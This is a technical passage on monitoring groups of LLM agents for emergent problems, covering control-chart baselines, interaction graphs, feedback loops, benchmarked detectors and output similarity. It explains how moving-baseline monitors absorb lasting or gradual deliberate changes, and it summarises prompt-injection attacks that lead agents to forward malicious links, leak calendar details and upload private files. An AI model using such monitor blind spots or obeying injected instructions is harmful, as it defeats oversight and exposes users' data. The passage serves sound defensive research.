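To draw the curve, the monitor measures how much the group's positions differ between each pair of dates, then applies multidimensional scaling again, this time to the dates. Suppose the positions differ by 1 between May and June, by 2 between June and July, and by 3 between May and July. The three months then fit on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and plotting these values against time shows that the group changed twice as much from June to July as from May to June. The curve's vertical direction is arbitrary, so a rise indicates neither improvement nor deterioration.

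*Euclidean mirrors and dynamics in network time series* (2022) developed the technique for networks that change over time. *Euclidean mirrors and first-order changepoints in network time series* (2024) warns that the curve depends on the number of dimensions and on the measure of difference between dates. For example, a measure that compares only the group's average position would miss agents spreading out evenly in all directions.

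Helm and colleagues applied a Shewhart chart to the curve and calculated its limits from a reference period. The choice of that period mattered a great deal.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline uses the same reference period throughout, such as the first three months of operation. A moving baseline uses only the most recent values, such as those from the last 20 days.

Helm and colleagues compared the two with five agents that ran on GPT-4o mini. They used 50 questions, 40 with permanent answers and ten with answers that changed, like the weather. Each agent started with the answers to ten questions and received updates only for its own two changing ones. In every round, it asked another randomly chosen agent five questions, so it could learn the rest only through conversation.

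Agents that kept the first answer they heard soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, the share of those questions for which they received updates directly. Agents that favoured recent answers did much better but kept moving on the map. Helm and colleagues set the fixed baseline on rounds 100 to 300 of a run with these learning agents. The curve later drifted below the lower limit and caused repeated alarms, although the agents were behaving as their designers intended. With a moving baseline of 200 rounds, the curve stayed mostly within the limits.

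The moving baseline pays for this by absorbing every lasting change. At each check, the monitor calculates

z = (current value − window mean) / window standard deviation

and raises an alarm if z is above 3 or below −3. Suppose that from some day on, a change adds the same amount d to every value. At first, the window holds only old values. The mean is still the old one, so z rises by d divided by the standard deviation, and a large change triggers an alarm. Once the window has filled with new values, the current value and the window mean are both higher by d, so d cancels out when the monitor subtracts one from the other. The standard deviation is the same as before the change, because adding the same amount to every value does not alter their spread. From then on, z varies exactly as it did before the change, and the chart raises alarms only at its ordinary false alarm rate.

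The table shows this for a 20-day window and a curve that varied around 10, with a standard deviation of 1, before rising to 14 and staying there.

| Day after the change | New values in the window | Window mean | Window standard deviation | Typical z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 10.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 11 | 10 | 12.0 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 21 | 20 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

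The typical value is back within the limits on the second day, long before the window is full, because mixing old and new values increases the spread. If f is the share of new values in the window, the typical z cannot exceed √((1 − f)/f), however large the change. This bound falls below 3 once more than a tenth of the window is new. Helm and colleagues' approximation treats the standard deviation as constant while the window fills, so it overstates how long a large change remains visible. A team with a moving baseline has to investigate the first alarm, because if it waits to see whether the alarms continue, they will probably stop even though the problem persists.

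A longer window absorbs changes more slowly and estimates the limits more accurately. For normally distributed values and limits of three standard deviations, the false alarm rate is about 0.9% with a window of 20 values and 0.3% with 200. But a longer window adjusts more slowly to legitimate learning. Helm and colleagues point out that a CUSUM does not avoid the problem of absorbed changes, because with a moving baseline it adds up only the deviations that occur while the window fills with values from after the change.

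Helm and colleagues also show that a monitor with a moving baseline can miss deliberate change if it is gradual. They conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and detect every harmful change. Their formal results cover only the two kinds of chart, and their simulations that needed many repeated runs use small programs instead of language models.

Several assumptions behind the formal results also fail in practice. The main one is that the curve's values are independent and always come from the same distribution while nothing is wrong. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this is false even in their own simulation, where learning makes the curve drift, but they expect the results to hold if the dependence between values fades over time. The absorption argument above requires only that the change adds a constant and leaves everything else the same, so it doesn't depend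 on independence. If a change also makes the agents more erratic, the alarm rate may differ even after the window has filled. Helm and colleagues also assume conditions on how strongly and how smoothly an agent's deliberate misbehaviour moves the curve, without deriving them from how agents behave.

Extra information can make it easier to choose between baselines, whether or not the conjecture is true. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, its staff know the new correct answer, so they can check whether reviewers moved towards it and then record a new fixed baseline. They can also draw a separate curve for questions whose answers should never change, such as whether an agent may pay the same refund twice. A fixed baseline suits these questions because, once all the agents know the answer, a change in their answers can't be legitimate learning. A moving baseline can cover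 the questions about stock and delivery times.

Another option is to plot how far the curve moves between dates instead of its position. Agents that learn at a steady pace would then produce a level line, and a sudden acceleration would stand out. Helm and colleagues mention this measure but use position in their experiments. Bridgeford and Helm leave distinguishing normal from abnormal drift in agents with memory to future work. They expect that a monitor would first need a period to learn the normal rate.

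### Using the method on a working system

The method can only detect changes that affect the answers to the chosen questions, and it can miss a change on one narrow subject when most of the questions are about other things. Bridgeford and Helm simulated agents that answered 20 questions 25 times each and changed by a fixed amount on some of them. The original test detected the change 93% of the time when it affected all the questions, 58% when it affected half, 19% when it affected a quarter, and 8% when it affected about one, which is hardly more than the false alarm rate. When the change on that one question was about 4.5 times as large, detection rose to 92%. The reviewers' new view of photographs could therefore go unnoticed among 50 questions unless their answers changed drastically. The shop can reduce this risk by testing each topic separately, but this produces more false alarms.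 Bridgeford and Helm offer no rule for deciding when a set of questions is broad enough.

The monitor must also be able to question the agents. An outsider can read what agents post on a network such as Moltbook but may have no way to put 50 questions to each of them. Even the agents' owner may affect the results by questioning them, because an agent with a memory may store the questions and behave differently afterwards. The shop can avoid this by questioning copies of its reviewers and then deleting the copies. The copies need the same memory and shared notes as the originals, because otherwise their answers would not reflect the remark about photographs.

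A more basic limitation is that each agent answers on its own, in a fresh conversation. The method can detect changes that interaction has left in an agent's memory or files, such as a rule that one reviewer picked up from another. It will probably miss behaviour that exists only while agents are exchanging messages, such as when agents keep returning cases to each other but each still answers questions about the rules sensibly. Bridgeford and Helm note that the method would need to be extended for agents whose answers depend on the earlier conversation.

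The published version of the curve is also retrospective. Helm and colleagues fit the map and the curve to all dates together, so the position for June depends partly on answers from July and August. A live monitor would have to fix the map using a reference period and add each new date without moving the old points. That reference period would need checking like any other baseline. Helm and colleagues describe ways to do this, but the alarms in their main experiments come from curves fitted to the complete run, so a live monitor might have produced different results.

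When the curve triggers an alarm, it doesn't identify the agent responsible. The team could keep a separate chart for each agent, but with 20 independent charts, each with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, at least one would raise a false alarm on about 6% of checks. The team could instead wait for the group's alarm and then test each agent for a change between the last normal date and the current one. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 20 agents at about 5%, it would require a p-value of at most 0.25% for each agent. This takes at least 399 shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(1 + B).

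Even a correct result identifies only the agent whose answers changed, and that agent may have been the last to adopt a mistake that began elsewhere. The distance between old and new answers also doesn't show how serious the change is, because a harmless change of wording and a dangerous change of policy can produce the same distance. Someone still has to compare the answers, starting with the questions that contributed most to the distance, and then search the traces for what the agent read between the two dates.

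## Mapping who influences whom and finding feedback loops

Probe questions can show that a reviewer has changed its view of photographs, but not where the new view came from or whether cases are going back and forth. The refund shop needs an interaction graph to find that out.

### Drawing the graph

An arrow in the interaction graph should mean that one agent's output reached another agent's prompt. A message still unread in a queue hasn't influenced any agent, so the graph should gain an arrow only when the harness delivers the message. In *DIG to Heal*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also record whether the receiver acted on each delivery, left it for later, forwarded it or discarded it.

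*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule, drawing an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever B acts directly after A. This suits its workflow, in which agents take turns and pass their output on. At the shop, where 20 reviewers work at once, the rule would link reviewers 7 and 8 just because their log entries are adjacent.

In *SentinelAgent*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) draw both agents and tools as points. They make one graph from the system's configuration, showing every contact it allows, and another from the run, showing the contacts that took place. An arrow that appears only in the run's graph represents an unplanned route.

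The shop can trace a remark more precisely by giving each version of the shared notes its own point in the graph, instead of the single point the notes have now. The remark's path then runs from the research agent to version 19, and from there to reviewer 12, who read that version. An arrow also runs from version 19 to version 20, because the text carries over. Until somebody deletes the remark, it can reach anyone who reads a later version.

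The simplest weight for an arrow is the number of messages. Dividing by the number of cases keeps a busy day from looking like a change in behaviour. But message volume is a poor guide to influence. If reviewer 12 reads 50 case files and one remark in the notes, the remark makes up 2% of its input but may still decide 30 of the 50 cases. The shop could also count how many later decisions repeat each remark.

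Each graph also needs a time slice, the period whose messages it includes. Suppose the decision agent sends reviewer 7 about 50 cases over a ten-hour day. About 66% of five-minute slices would contain no message between them, so the arrow would keep disappearing even if the agents' behaviour hadn't changed. With one-hour slices, less than 1% would be empty. A whole day gives steadier counts but hides short episodes and the order of events. It is best to record the exact time of every message and use slices only for counting.

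### Measures and what they can reveal

The shop has 20 reviewers and four other agents, so there are 24 × 23 = 552 possible arrows between agents. On a normal day, messages create 62 arrows, and 60 of them start or end at a reviewer.

| Measure | Calculation | Normal value at the shop | What a change may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrows | Arrows absent from the baseline | 0 | An unplanned channel |
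| Density | Arrows ÷ possible arrows | 62/552 = 11% | Agents have begun to confer, or have withdrawn |
| Reciprocity | Share of arrows with an arrow back | 0% | Bargaining or discussion between pairs |
| Concentration | Σ s², where s is each agent's share of the remarks that others read | 0.05 if 20 reviewers contribute equally | One agent's view is spreading |
| Communities | Messages within groups compared with chance | Depends on the teams | A clique, or groups that have stopped cooperating |
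| Strongly connected group | Agents that can all reach one another along arrows | 22 agents | More agents can take part in a feedback loop |

If all the reviewers began writing to one another, they would add 380 arrows. Density would rise to 80% and reciprocity to 86%, but the strongly connected group would stay the same because the research agent, the decision agent and the reviewers already formed a loop. If the payment agent instead began writing remarks that the research agent reads, density would barely change, but the strongly connected group would grow to 23 agents. Mistakes in payments could then affect later refunds. Every loop lies inside a strongly connected group, so an investigator looking for loops can ignore the rest of the graph.

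Reciprocity is zero at the shop even though reviewers return cases every day, because it detects only loops of two arrows. The loop from research to decision to reviewer and back to research has three.

Suppose reviewer 12 comes to write 62% of the remarks that others read, while the other 19 reviewers write 2% each. The concentration index rises from 0.05 to 0.39, and its inverse, the effective number of authors, falls from 20 to about 2.6. Applying the same index to requests for a shared resource would show whether agents are crowding into one queue.

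A common measure of communities is modularity:

Q = Σ [L꜀/L − (K꜀/2L)²]

Here L is the total number of messages, L꜀ the number within group c, and K꜀ the number of times a member of the group sends or receives a message. Suppose 20 reviewers in two teams of ten exchange 100 messages, 45 within each team and 10 between them. K꜀ is 100 for each team, so Q = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.4. If the reviewers mixed at random, Q would be about zero for two teams chosen in advance. But an algorithm that searches for the best split will find some structure even in random messages, so the analyst should compare its Q with the values it finds for shuffled messages.

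New arrows are the easiest sign to explain to staff, but a short baseline makes them unreliable. An arrow that appears on 5% of days has a 21% chance of being absent from a 30-day baseline. With 100 such arrows, the shop would mistake about one existing contact a day for a new one. A 90-day baseline would reduce this to about one every 20 days.

### When a closed path is a feedback loop

A feedback loop requires a closed path, but a closed path does not prove that information travelled all the way around it. Suppose A wrote to B at 11:00, B to C at 10:00 and C to A at 9:00. The day's graph shows a circle, but A's message to B came an hour too late to affect B's message to C. If message times were random, only half of three-message circles and one in six four-message circles would have an order that allowed information to return to where it started.

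Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by making each point in the graph a single action or message instead of an agent. Arrows run only forward in time, so the graph cannot contain a cycle. A feedback loop appears as a path that passes through the same agent more than once. In refund R-0412, the path runs from research at 09:03:00 through decision and reviewer 7 to research again at 09:04:00.

The investigator then has to check the message's content. R-0412 counts as a return because reviewer 7's message is about the file the research agent had just sent. A message about a different case would not count, even if the same reviewer sent it a minute later.

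Loops through shared notes are harder to recognise because agents reword what they read. The research agent writes that carrier B's files lack delivery dates. Reviewer 12 repeats this in its own words. Later, the research agent reads the reviewer's remark, takes it as independent confirmation and writes that the files *never* have dates. The claim is now stronger, with no new evidence. Ma and colleagues include this in *EAIR* as "false corroboration from shared provenance" but did not simulate it. Finding it requires tracing each version of the claim back to its source.

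### Loop gain

Suppose reviewers return a share r of the cases they see, however often they have already seen them. The average number of times a case goes through review is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r).

| Share returned | Average passes per case | Cases returned at least five times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.001% |
| 30% | 1.43 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2 | 3% |
| 80% | 5 | 33% |
| 90% | 10 | 59% |

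The loop gain here is r, because each return leads to another with probability r. Increasing r from 30% to 40% adds about a quarter of a pass per case, but increasing it from 80% to 90% adds five passes. A team that waits until the workload is a problem may therefore have little time to react.

This loop cannot grow, because a case can come back only once for each time it goes out. Growth requires a step that turns one task into several. If the research agent starts splitting difficult cases so that each return leads on average to 1.1 further returns, 100 returns become about 260 after ten rounds and 1,700 after 30. The number keeps rising until the shop reaches a limit, such as its computing budget or a cap on returns.

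A cap on returns can hide a high return rate. If the shop allows at most three returns, a return rate of 80% produces an average of 2.95 passes instead of five. The workload looks tolerable, but over half of all cases reach the cap. The shop should therefore calculate the gain from the share of returns that lead to another return, leaving out cases once they reach the cap.

The average can also hide cases that never finish. Suppose ten of 1,000 customers have no receipt, and reviewers always return their cases to ask for one. Reviewers return the other 990 cases 29.3% of the time. The overall return rate on the first pass is 30%, which looks harmless. After five returns, only about 12 cases are left, including the ten without receipts, and the return rate among them is 88%. Calculating the gain separately for each round would show this rise.

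The shop can estimate the gain of a loop that can branch by dividing the number of further returns by the number of returns that set them off. It should leave out the latest returns, which have not had time to lead to others. If 100 returns set off 110 more, the estimate is 1.1, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.3, so the shop cannot tell whether the loop will die out. If 2,000 returns set off 2,200 more, the interval is 1.05 to 1.15. These intervals assume the returns are independent.

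A loop with a gain above 1 may run for weeks without causing trouble. If the number of further returns caused by each return follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, a chain that starts from a single return with a gain of 1.1 has an 82% chance of eventually dying out. If 100 returns start together, at least one chain will almost certainly persist. A month without trouble is therefore weak evidence that a loop is safe, particularly if few cases entered it.

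### Several loops at once

Feedback loops that would each die out in isolation can grow when they feed each other. Suppose reviewers can also send the decision agent a query about a rule. The shop counts what each kind of message leads to on average.

| One message of this kind | New returns | New queries |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Query | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Returns lead to more returns with a gain of 0.5, and queries lead to more queries with the same gain, but each also leads to the other. If one round has 100 returns, the next has 50 returns and 90 queries, followed by 61 returns and 90 queries, then 67 and 100, then 73 and 110. After the first few rounds, the total grows by 10% each time.

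The growth rate is the largest eigenvalue of the table, read as a matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which some fixed mix of messages grows in each round, and the largest one eventually dominates. For a table with a and b in its top row and c and d below, it is

λ = (a + d)/2 + √[((a − d)/2)² + bc].

Here, λ = 0.5 + √(0.9 × 0.4) = 1.1. As with a single loop, activity dies out by itself only if λ is below 1. For more kinds of message, a standard computer routine can calculate λ.

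The matrix also shows where a repair would help. If the decision agent answers queries more clearly, so that a query leads to 0.1 returns instead of 0.4, λ falls to 0.5 + √0.09 = 0.8, even if a return leads directly to another return as often as before.

Filling in the table is the hard part. If a reviewer reads three messages and then returns a case, the log has to record which of them prompted the return. If it doesn't, the analyst can divide the credit equally, but should check whether λ stays on the same side of 1 under other divisions. Loop gain measures only how much activity a loop produces, so it could miss the exaggerated remark about carrier B, which could spread without adding any messages.

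### Testing whether the graph has changed

If the shop tested each of the 62 usual arrows separately with limits of three standard deviations, it would have at least one false alarm on about 15% of days, even if the counts were independent and normally distributed. It could instead calculate a single distance between two graphs, such as the sum of squared differences between their weights, and compare it with the distances between ordinary days. This reduces false alarms but can miss a change that involves only a few agents.

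Spectral embedding looks for changes in the pattern of contacts. It gives each agent a position x such that multiplying the coordinates of two agents and adding the results approximates how likely they are to be in contact:

xᵢ · xⱼ ≈ Aᵢⱼ

The positions come from the largest eigenvalues of the contact matrix A and their eigenvectors. If contact has a direction, each agent gets one position as a sender and another as a receiver.

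For example, in a system with two teams of ten reviewers, two members of the same team might have an 80% chance of being in contact on a given day, and members of different teams a 20% chance. The first team's members are at about (0.71, 0.55) and the second team's at (0.71, −0.55). The dot product of two reviewers' positions gives their chance of contact, which is 0.71² + 0.55² ≈ 0.8 within a team and 0.71² − 0.55² ≈ 0.2 between teams. If reviewer 7, on the first team, starts conferring with the second team instead of its own, its number of contacts hardly changes, but its second coordinate moves from 0.55 to −0.55.

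The calculation can return the same map rotated or mirrored, so the analyst has to align the maps from two different days before comparing them, or calculate both together. To judge whether an agent's movement is more than chance, the analyst can simulate many days from the baseline contact probabilities and see how far an agent moves when its probabilities stay the same.

Scan statistics suit a sudden burst of messages in a small group. For each agent i, the monitor counts the messages Nᵢ among that agent and its direct contacts, then compares the count with the agent's own past. The test statistic is the largest result for any agent:

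S = max [(Nᵢ − meanᵢ) / standard deviationᵢ]

Suppose reviewer 3 and its contacts normally exchange 12 messages a day, with a standard deviation of 3.5. One day, four of them begin to confer and the count rises to 36, almost seven standard deviations above normal. The 24 extra messages would go unnoticed in a count of all the messages the shop's agents send, which is more than 4,000 a day.

Taking the largest of 24 values makes a false alarm more likely. With a limit of three standard deviations, S would exceed it by chance on about 3% of days, or once a month. A limit of four would reduce this to once in several years if counts were normally distributed. Small counts are not normally distributed, so the shop should set the limit using counts from ordinary days. A mean calculated only from recent days will absorb lasting changes, as the moving baselines do in Helm and colleagues' control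 charts.

### Earlier work on simulated flocks

Researchers tried to detect emergence from interaction before language-model agents existed. Birdsey and Szabo (2014), in *An Architecture for Identifying Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated birds that follow simple rules about their neighbours and sometimes form a flock. They drew a graph for every two, five or ten steps of the simulation and compared it with the graph of a known flock. A reference flock of 20 birds helped them recognise flocking among 50. The method needs an example of the behaviour, so it cannot detect behaviour that nobody has seen before.

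Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014), in *Understanding Complex Systems*, also tried measuring the amount of interaction directly. They scored each state of the bird simulation from 0 to 1, either by how close the birds were or by how many were reacting to a neighbour. With 4,096 birds, 442 of 4,868 states scored at least 0.8 by closeness and 2,583 did by the number reacting, so the choice of measure greatly affects which states stand out. Szabo and colleagues left testing the accuracy of both measures to future work and warned that they may miss indirect interaction.

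These methods assume an observer who can see every agent. O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke (2017), in *Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems*, proposed DETect, an algorithm that distributes the task instead. It is hard to know which variables to watch when both the agents and their surroundings keep changing, as Nallur notes in *eamonn otoole submits his thesis on decentralized emergence detection*, and this difficulty remains for language-model agents.

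### SentinelAgent

SentinelAgent, developed by He and colleagues, is a separate monitor that builds a graph of other agents' interactions while they work. One safety model checks the graph's nodes for attempts to override an agent's instructions and for invented tool calls. Another checks its edges for messages that contain hidden instructions. The monitor also compares the sequence of contacts along each path with a library of known risky routes.

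A language model drafts the library from the system's configuration, and human experts correct it. The researchers considered treating every unexpected path as an attack but decided against it because it would cause too many false alarms. When a path matches one in the library, the monitor checks its points and arrows again with a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the case to a human.

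He et al. tried the monitor on two systems. One was an email assistant with separate agents for sorting, summarising and replying to messages. In one attack, an email asked the assistant to forward a notice with a malicious link, and the reply agent did so. In another, a stranger asked what the user was doing, and the reply agent looked in the calendar and told the stranger about a dinner. He et al. report that the monitor detected both attacks.

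The graph contributed little to these detections, and the useful evidence was in the content, such as the unauthorised recipient. The forwarded email went from the inbox to the sorting agent, the reply agent and the outgoing mail, just as an ordinary automatic reply does. He and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks share a path with normal work, but they also list the step from the sorting agent to the reply agent as a warning sign. A rule based on that step would flag every automatic reply.

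The path was more informative in the other system, Microsoft's Magentic-One, where an orchestrator assigns work to agents that read files, browse the web and run code. One text file contained a claim that it could only be read by running it as a program. The code agent ran it and uploaded a private file to an outside server. The path from a file to the code agent and then to another tool differed from the normal paths, and the monitor matched it with a stored pattern.

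He and colleagues built the attacks themselves and report no detection rate or false alarm rate. They also say in the introduction that the monitor detects collusion between agents, but in both case studies the harmful instructions came from outside. The results therefore provide little evidence about detecting emergent behaviour, which may have no attacker and no route in the library.

### Cooperation without assigned roles

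Yang and colleagues' method, the Dynamic Interaction Graph (DIG), is closer to that problem. They studied agents that have no fixed roles and decide for themselves how to divide a task and whom to contact. Their monitor briefly holds each new message, checks the graph for seven patterns and, if it finds one, adds information to the message or redirects it.

| Pattern | What the graph shows | How it might look at the shop |
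|---|---|---|
| Early termination | A final answer while other work is unfinished | Payment while a document check is still open |
| Missing termination | No work left, but no final answer | A complete file that nobody decides on |
| Orphaned event | An output without a recipient | A delivery record sent to no one |
| Deadlock | Work left, but no active agent | Two agents waiting for each other |
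| Excessive rerouting | A message forwarded repeatedly without anyone acting on it | A case passed from reviewer to reviewer |
| Cross-lineage aggregation | One agent combines outputs with no common origin | Two customers' documents in one file |
| Repeated work | Several agents act on the same task | Two reviewers checking one case |

Checking for these patterns takes little effort because it requires no judgement about what the messages mean. But some patterns can be harmless. For example, the shop might deliberately have two reviewers check the same expensive refund. Yang and colleagues do not report how often a pattern was a real problem.

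Instead, they measured whether the repairs improved the result. Agents had to split up a job, process the parts and merge them. The error score is the share of the job left undone plus the share done too often. Each set-up had ten runs with the repairs and ten without. In the table below, each agent can process 1,000 units. The last column shows the improvement divided by its standard error, which is calculated from the spread between runs.

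| Task | Error without repairs | Error with repairs | Improvement in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, 6,000 units | 0.100 | 0.017 | 1.0 |
| Six agents, 12,000 units | 0.850 | 0.775 | 3.3 |
| Four agents, steps in a fixed order | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1.7 |

Chance could easily explain the 83% reduction that Yang and colleagues highlight for six agents with 6,000 units. The evidence is much stronger for the smaller improvement with 12,000 units, though the agents still failed to do most of the job in that case.

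In the 12,000-unit task, detected problems rose from 3.5 per run without repairs to 8.8 with them. Yang and colleagues explain that repairs keep agents working, which gives more problems time to appear. More detected problems after a repair therefore don't prove that the repair made things worse. In a single test with 20 agents, the repaired system produced a valid answer within 70 seconds, while the unrepaired one had produced none after 120. The monitor flagged 16 problems along the way, half of them repeated work.

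### Measured detection rates

Ma, Hofmann and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of detectors. They had agents running on five language models solve simulated escape rooms, where each step has a known correct answer. They tested 25 detection methods on 17,180 actions, about 20% of them wrong. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random wrong action as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5.

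| Method | Uses a graph | Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | Labelled correct and wrong actions | 0.88 |
| G-Safeguard | Yes | Labelled correct and wrong actions | 0.83 |
| G-Safeguard | Yes | Only a few labelled wrong actions | 0.80 |
| DOMINANT | Yes | Correct actions only | 0.70 |
| One-class SVM | No | Correct actions only | 0.60 |
| TAM | Yes | Correct actions only | 0.42 |
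| BlindGuard | Yes | Correct actions only | 0.42 |

A general-purpose method without a graph did best when there were plenty of labelled errors. When only correct examples were available, which is more common for emergent behaviour, a graph method did best, but two others did worse than guessing.

Even DOMINANT's 0.70 is less useful than it sounds. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues set each method to flag as many actions as there were errors in the test data. Based on the scores they report, DOMINANT caught about 27% of the wrong actions and raised false alarms on about 16% of the correct ones. Random flagging caught about 18% of the wrong actions and raised false alarms on 18% of the correct ones. At the shop, which records about 7,500 steps a day, DOMINANT's false alarm rate would mean about 1,200 false alarms a day.

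The benchmark tests graphs under unfavourable conditions. The escape-room workflow fixes the order of most steps, so the arrows look similar whether an answer is right or wrong. Many errors are also arithmetic mistakes by a single agent. The results therefore don't show how well a graph reveals a new channel or a growing loop. However, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues split individual actions at random between training and testing, so steps from the same run could appear in both sets. This may have inflated the scores of the methods that learned from labelled errors.

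They also found that detectors were slightly worse at catching the first error in a chain than at catching comparable isolated errors, and often better at catching errors in the middle. An alarm may therefore point to an agent that received a mistake from another agent, so the investigator should follow the arrows backwards from the flagged agent.

Most graph detectors look for a compromised agent. *SAIGuard* (2026), for example, compares its defence with methods including G-Safeguard, which learns to find harmful agents from who communicates with whom. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tests attacks through prompts, tools and memory on groups arranged as chains, trees, stars and random networks. It always labels the three agents with the highest scores as attackers. This makes methods easy to compare, but a live monitor with the same rule would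 flag three agents in every healthy group. It would also wrongly label three agents as attackers when ordinary agents form a harmful loop.

### Influence that the graph does not show

Contact is easily mistaken for influence. For example, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues classify an agent's failure as error propagation if it follows an earlier failure in the same puzzle, but some of those agents might have failed anyway. Finding out would require cutting the link or correcting the first error, then running the task again.

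Influence can also travel where there is no arrow, as it did through the OpenAI agents' unplanned channel.

Public signals are harder to handle, because adding the missing point to the graph may not help. Even with the listings board added, the graph of Anthropic's price-matching sellers would look the same as that of honest competitors, who also post prices and read their rivals' offers. An analyst could tell the two groups apart only from their prices.

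An interaction graph can also miss harmful content that travels along a normal route. Yang and colleagues prove that their graph is sufficient for any diagnosis that depends only on the structure of the interactions. Such a diagnosis is the same for two runs with identical structure, even if one contains correct refund rules and the other contains false ones, so an investigator still has to read the messages to tell them apart.

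The graph can reduce that reading. When Ma and colleagues gave their AI auditor for *EAIR* a bare interaction graph to navigate each trace, it read 22% fewer tokens and still found every planted failure.

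## Measuring whether agents' outputs are becoming alike

Copies of one model can agree without exchanging messages, so an interaction graph may not show that the refund shop's 20 reviewers have become alike. The shop also has to compare their outputs.

### Three kinds of variation

Output variance covers how much one agent's repeated answers differ and how much answers differ between agents given the same input. Both are distinct from how much the group's total result varies over time, and the three do not necessarily rise and fall together.

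Suppose the shop gives the same borderline claim to all 20 reviewers every day and deletes their memory of it afterwards. The table compares three imaginary groups of reviewers, each averaging ten approvals a day.

| Group | Chance that two answers from one reviewer differ | Chance that two reviewers differ on the same day | Standard deviation of daily approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer decides at random | 50% | 50% | 2.2 |
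| Ten always approve and ten always refuse | 0% | 53% | 0 |
| All follow one reviewer, who decides at random | 50% | 0% | 10 |

On any single day, about half the reviewers approve in both the random group and the group with two fixed camps, so a team can tell these groups apart only by repeating the question. The reviewers that follow one another agree perfectly every day, but their number of approvals jumps between 0 and 20. A team would call this group the most consistent if it measured only agreement, and the least consistent if it measured only the number of approvals.

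### Measures for choices, texts, judgements and errors

For choices from a list, the usual measure is entropy. If pⱼ is the share of answers that choose option j, then

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ,

and 2^H is the effective number of options. If the 20 reviewers divide equally between four reasons for a refusal, H is 2 and the effective number is 4. If 17 give the same reason and the other three give one each, the effective number falls to 1.8.

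The shop can calculate the entropy H for each reviewer's repeated answers and for all the answers together. The pooled entropy minus the average individual entropy measures the variation that comes from lasting differences between reviewers. For the borderline claim, the result is 0 bits if every reviewer decides at random and 1 bit if there are two fixed camps.

For free text, the shop can use the average distance between text vectors, the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces. For two vectors x and y, the distance is

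d = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Averaging d over one agent's repeated answers measures that agent's own variation, and averaging it over pairs of agents measures the variation between them.

For judgements such as "pay" or "refuse", simple agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

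α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is how often two judgements of the same case disagree, and Dₑ is how often two judgements picked at random from all cases would disagree. If reviewers approve 90% of cases, Dₑ is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Reviewers that disagree on 9% of cases therefore have an alpha of only 0.5, although they agree 91% of the time.

Two perfect reviewers would have an alpha of 1, so high agreement is no fault in itself. Where the shop knows the right answers, it can measure the correlation of errors instead. If two reviewers have error rates p₁ and p₂ and are both wrong on a share p₁₂ of cases, then

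r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose each reviewer is wrong on five of 100 cases. If they err independently, both will be wrong on an average of 0.25 cases. If both are wrong on two cases, r is (0.02 − 0.0025)/0.0475, or 0.37. One more shared error would raise it to 0.58, so 100 cases are too few for a reliable estimate when errors are this rare.

### The effective number of independent agents

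Averaging over many agents is useful because their deviations partly cancel out. For example, a strict reviewer offsets a lenient one, so the total varies less than any one reviewer's behaviour would suggest. When agents become alike, they deviate in the same direction and their deviations add up.

To calculate the effect, suppose each of n agents produces a result with variance σ², and r is the average correlation between two agents' results. The variance of the total is the sum of the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each of which averages rσ²:

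Var(total) = nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ² = nσ² [1 + (n − 1)r].

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, σ² [1 + (n − 1)r] / n. For m independent agents, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents whose average would be equally stable:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

The last column of the table shows the variance formula applied to the shop's daily refusals. In the formula, r is the correlation between two reviewers' daily counts.

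| Average correlation r | Effective number, 20 reviewers | Effective number, 40 reviewers | Standard deviation of daily refusals, 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 12.6 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 13.6 | 17.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 56.6 |

A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice in any one pair of reviewers, but it halves the effective number and raises the daily standard deviation from 12.6 to about 18. Adding reviewers soon stops helping, because the variance of the average never falls below rσ² and the effective number therefore cannot exceed 1/r (*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, 2026). In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Baronchelli similarly argues that millions of nominally independent traders can behave like a handful if they think alike.

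Agents' errors can be correlated even when the agents don't influence one another. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that even independent samples from one model are correlated because some questions are harder than others. Suppose 20 reviewers never err on 90 of 100 cases, but on the other ten each independently has a 50% chance of being wrong. The overall error rate is 5%, but r is 0.47 and the effective number of reviewers is 2. Two independent blocks of ten identical reviewers would have exactly the same r.

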